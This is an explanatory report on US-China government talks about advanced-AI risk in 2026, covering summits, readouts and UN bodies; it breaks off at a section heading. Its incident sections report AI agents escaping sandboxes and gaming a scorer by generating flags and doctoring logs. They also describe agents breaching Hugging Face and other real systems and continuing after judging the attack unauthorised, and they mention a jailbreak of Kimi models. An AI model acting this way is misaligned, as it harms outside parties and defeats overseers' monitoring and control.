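# US-China talks on the risks of advanced AI, and the part company leaders play in them

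## What the talks are about and why they gained urgency in 2026

The United States and China are home to nearly all the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their governments have talked on and off since 2023 about its dangers. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to hold a dialogue on these dangers and open a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Company leaders have also pressed proposals. Two days before the White House announced the agreement, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, spoke to the UN Security Council. AI developers asked for international safety standards there, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported.

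### Who builds frontier AI

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The best-known Chinese developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models.

The size of the gap between the two groups is a matter of judgement. In August, Avcioglu (2026) wrote in *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivals the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, still gives the United States the advantage, but he told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. That belief probably matters as much as the actual gap, because a government that thinks it can catch up has less reason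 to accept rules that would keep it behind, and the government in the lead has less reason to pause.

Other states can test models, restrict their use at home or refuse to buy them, but most of the companies that train the strongest models are under US or Chinese legal authority. Britain and France argued for public control of AI at the UN Security Council, though neither could bring it about alone. If only one of the United States and China restricts its companies, that country falls behind and someone still builds a dangerous system. If both do, no third country looks able to overtake them soon.

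The US and Chinese AI industries differ in how they release models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their strongest models but keep them on servers they control, where they can switch them off. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3 (the numbers that training produces), which lets anyone download, alter and run the model. A company cannot recall an open-weight model like this once others have copied it, so any Chinese promise about one would have to take effect before publication.

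### The risks on the table

Shortly before the September summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups (Arab48, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"*, 2026). The wider debate covers four kinds of risk, which differ in how much one government can do about them alone.

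**Accidents by autonomous agents.** An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, running commands, opening web pages and writing files, with little or no human approval. If its task is badly framed, an agent can cause harm that nobody intended. With internet access, it can reach a server in Shanghai as easily as one in the next room, so these accidents can cross borders.

**Misuse** means deliberately using a model to cause harm, for instance through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In July 2026 the security-testing company Mindgard got two Kimi models to explain how to make a biological weapon and how to carry out a contract killing, according to a BBC report relayed in LB.ua's *Китайські моделі ШІ Kimi розповіли дослідникам як створити біологічну зброю* (2026). The testers used jailbreaking, which means giving a model elaborate instructions that get it to ignore its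 refusals. The test showed that the refusals can fail, but not whether the answers would have worked in a laboratory. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, said it was discussing the findings with Mindgard. American models are also targets for misuse. Anthropic said it had found and stopped attempts to use one of its models for work that could have contributed to biological weapons, and Google's threat analysts see a growing trade in stolen log-ins to AI services. People in any country can use Chinese or American models, and pathogens can spread across borders. The two governments' interests overlap most plainly on misuse, because neither gains from a terrorist attack with a biological weapon.

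**Military escalation** involves two states by definition. If an AI-driven intrusion hit a sensitive network, the affected government would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether it was an accident, a crime or the start of a war. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, divides possible incidents into unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The victim may be unable to tell them apart. Sisson told VOA that news of any incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

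**Loss of human control** is the fear that people will no longer be able to correct AI systems or switch them off. Altman told the Security Council that AI could come to make decisions people no longer understand or control, and Amodei spoke of "a risk to humanity as a whole". Much of the worry is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement. Some evidence on how near that is comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that most of the acceleration came from AI's help with the research, according to The Indian Express'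 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Human researchers still direct the work. The estimate is only precise enough to say "about twice as fast". The benchmark index is Anthropic's own, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could report and that METR's own staff disagreed on some points.

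Loss of control is an awkward subject for negotiation. It would begin inside one company's data centre, under one country's law, where no foreign government could see it. A mild case would remain a domestic problem, but a severe one would affect every country. This makes it the risk on which the other government has the most to lose and the least information. Each government can act at home on many other complaints about AI, such as lost jobs or harm to children from chatbots, whatever the other does.

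### The incidents of 2026

Until the summer, accidents caused by AI agents were mostly a topic for specialists. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must find a flaw in a piece of software, exploit it and bring back a hidden string of characters, the "flag". The agents ran in sandboxes, virtual computers that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet and from one another, but OpenAI let them install software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents began leaving notes in that store for others to read and exploited flaws in it to send requests to the internet.

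Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board were from those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate flags without doing the exercise. They then acted as if the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and looked for clues to how it worked. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face log-in credentials exposed on the internet. On 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by the next day they had administrator-level access to several server clusters. From 13 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network and took full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to get around, so they gained nothing from the effort.

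In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. When the package store went down in early July, the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know what the board was, and the tests resumed after a repair. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company "missed and failed to act on" such signs.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators were outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and OpenAI did not pay them. They had six days on site and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the earlier warning signs or the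 later takeover of OpenAI's cluster. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say that, except where they note it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major one, and perhaps the last. The agents were trying to get a passing score. The investigators found that even when the agents tried to doctor their own logs, they were aiming to fool the automated scorer, with no sign of a plan against people. The incident is therefore strong evidence for the risk of accidents, but weaker evidence for the risk of losing human control. Still, some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and carried on. Isolation, separation and monitoring all failed against the same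 agents within about ten days.

The breach at Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, the company disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Another, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. Only the newest of the three models stopped on its own after seeing evidence that its target was real. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the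 models' alignment. That interpretation favours the company, although the open internet connection does support it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, from January test sessions that its first search had missed, and hired METR to investigate.

Two other episodes bore more directly on relations between countries. VOA reported that, according to the Australian government, an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, which meant a private American company's system had got into a US ally's records. Reuters found that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and a number of other sites. OpenAI had not disclosed those hijackings before Reuters reported them.

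A Chinese company, Moonshot, had the problem too. On 7 August the US firm Frontier Security said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, but had not tried to break into outside websites. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Since Moonshot planned to publish that model's weights too, others may be able to train some of the ability back in. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

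The delays may be the most worrying part for two nuclear-armed governments. Agents were inside Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect the breach to its own test until 20 July. Anthropic took about three months to notice its April cases and longer to notice the one in January, and the first two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. If OpenAI's agents had landed in a Chinese hospital network instead, Washington could not have told Beijing for nine days that it was an accident, because the company responsible would not have known its test was the cause. Beijing was following events. *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gave a sober account in English within a day of Anthropic's disclosure.

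### The language of the talks

Diplomats use "Track 1" for official talks between serving government representatives, such as the Trump-Xi summit. Track 2 talks are unofficial and bring together experts and former officials who cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. For example, American and Chinese professors might draft a joint list of dangerous AI abilities. If a serving diplomat sits in on their meeting, it becomes Track 1.5.

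The US and Chinese governments each published a readout, or official account, of the September summit, and the two differ on the name and timing of the AI talks. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026". ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages together, and their wording is otherwise nearly identical.

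The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", a name Trump coined because he disliked the term AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI". The name can cause confusion because researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, which does not yet exist. When an American official refers to an "SI incident", the official may mean a malfunction in an ordinary AI office assistant.

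A confidence-building measure, such as the new incident channel, lowers the chance that one side misreads the other but does not limit what either may build. Verification means checking that a party keeps its promises. For example, if both governments pledged not to train any model using more than a certain amount of compute (processing power, counted in operations or in chips), they might verify the pledge by sending inspectors to count chips in each other's data centres.

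### Four views of what the talks should aim at

Some company leaders and scientists, Amodei among them, want the developers of frontier AI to slow down until safeguards catch up, and want Washington and Beijing to agree to uphold the slowdown. The Trump administration wants the United States to keep its lead and rejects any global regulator. The Chinese government puts development first and wants the United Nations to lead in writing the rules. Several American specialists on China and security would settle for small steps, such as incident warnings, shared tests and human control of weapons. They would begin with a conversation about how each country sees the risks, which Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls the "low-hanging fruit".

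## The official talks between Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2026

In three years of official contact about AI, the US and Chinese governments have held one known session devoted to the subject, in Geneva in May 2024. They have otherwise discussed it at summits and trade talks, alongside tariffs, Taiwan and Iran, and their written agreements on it would fit on one page.

| Date and place | Who led | What the governments wrote down about AI |
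|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023, Woodside, California | Biden and Xi | Agreement to open government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | White House and State Department officials; a Chinese foreign ministry department head | Separate accounts, no joint text |
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Autumn 2025, Busan | Trump and Xi | A passing mention by Xi |
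| Mid-May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi | Chinese confirmation of a formal AI dialogue |
| 20 September 2026, New York | Bessent and He Lifeng | No separate text known; results went into the Washington texts |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | An AI dialogue and an incident channel, in two separate texts |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | One sentence from Xi in the Chinese account |

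### One round of talks under Biden

Joe Biden and Xi opened discussion of AI's risks in Woodside, California, during a summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies. According to the White House, they agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI systems and how to make them safer. Beijing listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the results. Press reports had predicted a stronger outcome, a joint pledge not to use AI in controlling drones and nuclear warheads. The leaders also reopened communication between their armed forces, which China had cut in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

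The first session took six months to arrange. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation to Geneva. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. American officials had told reporters that they would not bargain over export controls, the rules that keep advanced US chips out of China. They also said they expected no joint statement, and the two sides issued none. The White House said afterwards that its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side protested against American restrictions on its AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for writing AI rules.

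American officials wanted to discuss AI risk without discussing US export controls on chips, but Chinese officials insisted on raising them. If the Americans had treated the controls as negotiable in a meeting about safety, China could have demanded concessions for attending the next one. Chinese officials would have seemed to accept the controls by discussing safety without mentioning them. The delegations were probably too junior to negotiate a trade anyway. After Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, China spoke of a second round at a suitable time, but none took place before Biden left office.

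Biden and Xi made the most specific promise of the period at the APEC summit in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They added that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments published the nuclear statement in closely matching words, so neither can easily deny making it.

The promise covers only the decision to fire, not the early-warning sensors, intelligence summaries and target lists on which a leader would base that decision. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would still have kept the promise. The leaders did not define "control" or set up a way to check compliance. They also gave up little, since neither country is known to have planned to let a machine launch. Still, the United States, Britain and France had made a similar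 commitment in 2022, and Xi matched it in Lima, as American officials had publicly asked China to do.

### The lapse of 2025

No official US-China session on AI is known to have taken place in 2025. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and within months the two countries were in a trade fight that briefly pushed tariffs above 100 per cent. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who handles economic affairs, met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur to negotiate lower tariffs. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, that autumn. The truce capped US tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20 per cent, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), an Al Jazeera report.

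AI risk was at most a side issue in Busan. The White House's fact sheet on the deal, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), opens with Chinese promises on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against US chipmakers. In Beijing's account, Xi listed AI alongside telecoms fraud and infectious disease as fields where the two countries might cooperate.

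The lapse probably shaped the later talks. The Biden officials who had gone to Geneva had left government, and nobody had kept using their channel to the Chinese foreign ministry to discuss AI. Bessent and He had spent a year learning to work together, and by the time the leaders returned to AI in 2026, they had the most-used channel between Washington and Beijing.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump went to Beijing in mid-May 2026, the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. The White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), led with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both governments have used for the relationship since. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that Trump and Xi had held "constructive exchanges" on AI. The South China Morning Post reported that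 the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI.

The leaders chartered two other bodies at the same summit, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. These boards are useful for comparison because the same two leaders made all three promises in the same week.

*What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of experts on US-Chinese science and technology run from Stanford University, treated the promise of the new channels as uncertain from the start. Four months later, Trump and Xi agreed again to set up an AI dialogue.

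### New York, and why the Treasury leads

Bessent and He spent Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters, preparing for Xi's visit to Washington. Jamieson Greer, Trump's trade representative, joined them (The Straits Times, *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). The trade truce headed the agenda because it would expire on 10 November. Washington was also pressing Beijing over rare-earth magnets, which are used in cars and chipmaking equipment. The agenda also included AI. Bessent said that officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, 2026).

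Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Bessent used the New York meetings to work on the incident channel in particular. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, and he had already met He Lifeng to create the AI dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He Lifeng runs the economic side for Xi. The Treasury seems to have been given AI because it was already handling talks with China.

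One clear advantage of this arrangement over Geneva is that the officials are more senior. A cabinet secretary and a vice-premier can each get an answer from their president within a day or so. Chhabra and Yang, who met in Geneva, were several ranks lower, and nobody above them had to explain why if the talks stalled.

It also ties AI to the trade calendar. Bessent and He meet when a tariff deadline approaches, and they also negotiate over rare earths, farm purchases and chips. The September summit extended the truce to 10 January 2027, so the next deadline falls less than four weeks after the leaders' planned meeting in Miami. If the truce collapses, Bessent and He would have to keep the AI dialogue going in the middle of a trade fight. Either side could also withhold cooperation on AI to win concessions on tariffs. There is no public evidence that this has happened yet, but China did raise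 chips at the Geneva session in 2024, when the Americans were trying to keep AI and trade separate.

Bessent's work on chip controls makes this more awkward. His department and the National Security Council wrote November's rule tightening China's access to advanced chips, although the Commerce Department issued it. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes him as more hawkish on China than Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who has favoured selling it American chips. In the week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent publicly faulted Lutnick's department for leaving a company with alleged links to chip smuggling off a trade blacklist. Beijing would presumably call Bessent about a runaway AI agent, but he is also one of the Americans working hardest to limit China's supply of chips, so Beijing may find it hard to tell which role he is acting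 in when he calls.

Another objection is that neither government has named the office that would run the incident channel. If Bessent's and He's own staffs run it, it will be better suited to planned conversations than to an overnight emergency, such as an intrusion that is still spreading.

### What the two governments wrote down in Washington

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Before the meeting, Trump wrote on social media that super intelligence would be "a big topic of discussion", but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." Xi said at the White House on the Thursday that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI development under human control, Khaleej Times reported. Xi's remark leaves room for new rules, although Trump's sounds like a promise not to make any.

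Late on Friday night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The next day China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own eight-point list in English, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two governments issued no joint communiqué. The American wording below is as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

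| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Does it exist? | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
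| Incident line | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

These passages are so similar that officials must have worked from a shared draft. The two versions differ more on other subjects, such as Iran. In the American version, Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, while in the Chinese version it should honour its own commitment not to develop one. By comparison, the two governments agreed on AI fairly easily, perhaps because they had promised so little.

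The difference between "established" and "agree on the establishment" could matter, because the American wording implies that the dialogue already exists and the Chinese wording implies that the two sides have only agreed to create it. This may only be a drafting habit, since the whole Chinese list is in the present tense. The dates are even less precise. A meeting in October would have satisfied "by November" but not "in November". Both texts also refer to the "next" exchange without identifying the previous one. Bessent's remark about picking up where officials had left off suggests that they were counting the conversations in Beijing or New York as the previous one.

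In November, the two sides still differed over what to call AI. Trump, who wants "super intelligence" in all US documents, told reporters on 20 November that Xi liked the term too. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of their 19 November meeting, still uses "artificial intelligence (AI)". The most likely explanation is that Xi did not object to the Americans using their own term but had no intention of adopting it.

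That courtesy matters because the two sides have not defined the thing they are naming. Berkowitz notes that nobody has said what kind of incident would be serious enough for the channel, or what one government would tell the other. In the researchers' older sense of "superintelligence", an "SI incident" would be very rare, while an "AI incident" could be a chatbot giving bad medical advice. An agent that breaks into a foreign company's servers falls somewhere between the two, and the texts leave its classification to later meetings.

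In the trade item on the Chinese list, the leaders endorse what their economic teams have agreed, including a US$30 billion tariff cut on each side, and "give instructions that they be implemented". The AI item, seventh of eight, has no such instruction. Below the list, the foreign ministry adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, separate from the AI channel, "as soon as possible". If an AI agent got into a military network, it is not obvious whether an officer should use the AI channel or the military one.

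### Shenzhen and the agreement nobody wrote down

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a state guesthouse in Shenzhen, where China was hosting that year's APEC summit. Bessent and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, sat beside Trump. The new American chip rule took effect the same day.

Bessent gave the fullest account of what they had said about AI, in an interview with the business channel CNBC after he got home. He called it one of the major achievements of the trip that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* carries three versions of the agreement from that interview, and they do not mean quite the same thing:

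- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

Suppose a general orders an offensive and then sends out a swarm of drones that pick their own targets. The last version allows this because a human launched the operation, but the first does not. It is even harder to settle what counts as "involved" and who decides which operations are "major". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

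VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Beijing's account has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He does not mention the military, the dialogue or the incident channel. The account presents this as Xi's proposal and uses "the two sides agreed" only for an action plan on the relationship in general. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg story written shortly after the meeting, describes the Chinese account as a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI, which goes further than the English text. Washington had not published its own account by then.

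Beijing's silence may not mean much. According to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the same account also left out the trade truce, rare earths, chip controls and China's farm purchases. At least some of those topics certainly mattered to both sides. Bessent was present for at least the opening of the meeting, and his report fits both Xi's sentence and the 2024 statement, so Xi probably said something of the kind. Only a Chinese text could settle whether he considers it a promise.

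The commitment Bessent described would cover every major military operation, while the 2024 Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, both governments published the Lima statement, and the broader commitment depends on Bessent's word. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that on the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin released a joint declaration in which they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks. That declaration could easily have included a line on human control of nuclear weapons.

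Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails". He did not say whether he meant a hotline, a limit on what companies may build, or something else. KJZZ found no detail on what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. In Shenzhen the same week, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. The two statements are compatible if he meant a private arrangement between the two governments that involves no international body. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

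### The missing November session

As of 4 December, the two governments were not known to have held the exchange they had promised for November. The best evidence is a South China Morning Post report, which The Free Press Journal relayed on 3 December. The report described the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear, and said that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the issue in Shenzhen.

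Trump and Xi discussed AI at their meeting in Shenzhen, and a defender of the talks could count that as the promised exchange. In September, the Korea Times had taken "the next exchange" in the fact sheet to mean the expected Shenzhen meeting. On that reading the two governments kept their word, but the "dialogue" is only a new name for a meeting the presidents were going to hold anyway. No official has yet sat down to define an incident.

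A formal session could have taken place in November and still been unannounced on 4 December, but this is unlikely. The Board of Trade, which came from the same summit in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced it six days later, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials can therefore meet without the public knowing for nearly a week, but they have good reason to announce a meeting once it has happened, especially when both governments had promised it and given a date.

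The two governments never set a date for the incident channel. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that the two sides should put it into practice by agreeing on what an AI accident is and which ones they must report. His remark suggests that the channel was not yet working. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network this week, Bessent could presumably telephone He Lifeng, as he could have done in August.

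Some of the delay has nothing to do with AI. The Shenzhen meeting did not produce a starting date for the US$30 billion tariff cut either, and investment plans have moved slowly. China has delivered only a fraction of the farm goods it promised beyond soybeans, even though those promises included specific figures. Kuo Yu-jen, a China specialist in Taiwan, told Reuters that Xi's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". On that view, an AI dialogue that exists only on paper suits Beijing well enough, because it keeps the relationship steady without Beijing having to give anything up. It may also suit the White House, since Trump can point to an agreement on AI safety without having to restrain any American company.

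Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investors' page relaying the South China Morning Post, lists AI regulation among the topics, along with trade and Taiwan. Beijing has announced export controls on certain robots from 29 December, and Reuters expects limits on some AI products to follow. Bessent and He will also have to deal with these measures before the truce runs out on 10 January.

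## The United Nations, the AI summits and the G7

The United States and China also discuss AI in several larger forums, which differ in who belongs and in what the members can decide. In the week the two countries agreed on an incident channel, their envoys were arguing about AI at the UN Security Council.

Only the UN Security Council, which has 15 members, can pass resolutions that bind every state. The United States and China are among its five permanent members, each of which can veto a resolution, so the Council can do nothing about AI that either country firmly opposes. In the General Assembly, every UN member has a vote and none has a veto, but resolutions on a subject like AI are only recommendations. The G20, a group of large economies, includes both countries and issues non-binding statements by consensus. The AI summits and the conferences on military AI are less formal. The host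 government chooses whom to invite and circulates a text that participants can choose to sign.

China is not a member of the G7, which consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada. In 2023 these governments drew up a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in 2026 their leaders had lunch with several company heads. China is also outside the network of government AI testing institutes that Washington launched in 2024, and outside Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI and its supply chains. At the second Pax Silica summit, in June 2026, an American under secretary of state announced a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" and urged governments not to treat AI mainly as something to restrict, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Allies can reach agreements faster in groups like these, but those agreements don't cover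 Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

| Meeting | Text | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| AI summit, Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on AI safety, including risk thresholds | Signed | Did not sign |
| AI summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI | Did not sign | Signed |
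| AI summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Signed | Signed |
| UN General Assembly, March 2024 | Resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Sponsored | Co-sponsored |
| UN General Assembly, July 2024 | Resolution on helping poorer states build AI capacity | Supported | Sponsored |
| Military AI conference, The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | Signed | Signed |
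| Military AI conference, Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | Signed | Did not sign |
| Military AI conference, A Coruña, February 2026 | Follow-up to the blueprint | Did not sign | Did not sign |

### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. It invited China over the objections of some British politicians, and Beijing sent a vice-minister of science and technology. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The summit also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with a Chinese nominee among its advisers.

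The Seoul summit came a week after the US-China session in Geneva. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without further safeguards. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, joined OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in separately promising to publish safety plans.

At the Paris summit the two governments reversed their earlier positions. China signed the closing statement with about 60 other parties, while the United States and Britain did not. Vice-president JD Vance warned Europeans in his speech there against regulating AI too heavily. The British government, by contrast, objected that the statement contained too little on global governance and national security.

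The United States and China both signed again in New Delhi, where more than 80 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that "a handful of countries" could not be left to decide AI's future. The next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told an audience in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. That the United States signed despite this position suggests that the declaration required little.

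### Resolutions, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue

The Biden administration sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on training and technology for developing countries, with American support. Neither country gave up much by backing the other's resolution, since both resolutions were mostly about sharing AI's benefits and neither covered military uses. China followed up with a "Group of Friends" at the UN, which has run three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives of member states, according to Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends*.

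In August 2025 the Assembly created two permanent bodies by consensus, also limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality. Each year they summarise research on AI's risks and opportunities in a report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments discuss those findings with companies and researchers. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The chairs of each meeting write a summary, which governments don't have to sign.

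The Trump administration allowed the resolution to pass but later opposed the panel. When the Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel still has two American and two Chinese members, and Bengio is one of its chairs.

Beijing backs both bodies. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, asked the Group of Friends in May to help advance them, and in September the foreign ministry called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. This position is easier for Beijing to take because neither body can inspect a laboratory or give orders to a company. Beijing has also proposed an international AI organisation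 of its own.

The panel can still create political problems for a government. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that, just as the Assembly opened in September 2026, the panel published an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. UN experts were describing an American company's accident to governments, most of which have no frontier developers of their own. If the panel publishes similar accounts about Chinese companies, Beijing's support for it will face a harder test.

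### The conferences on military AI

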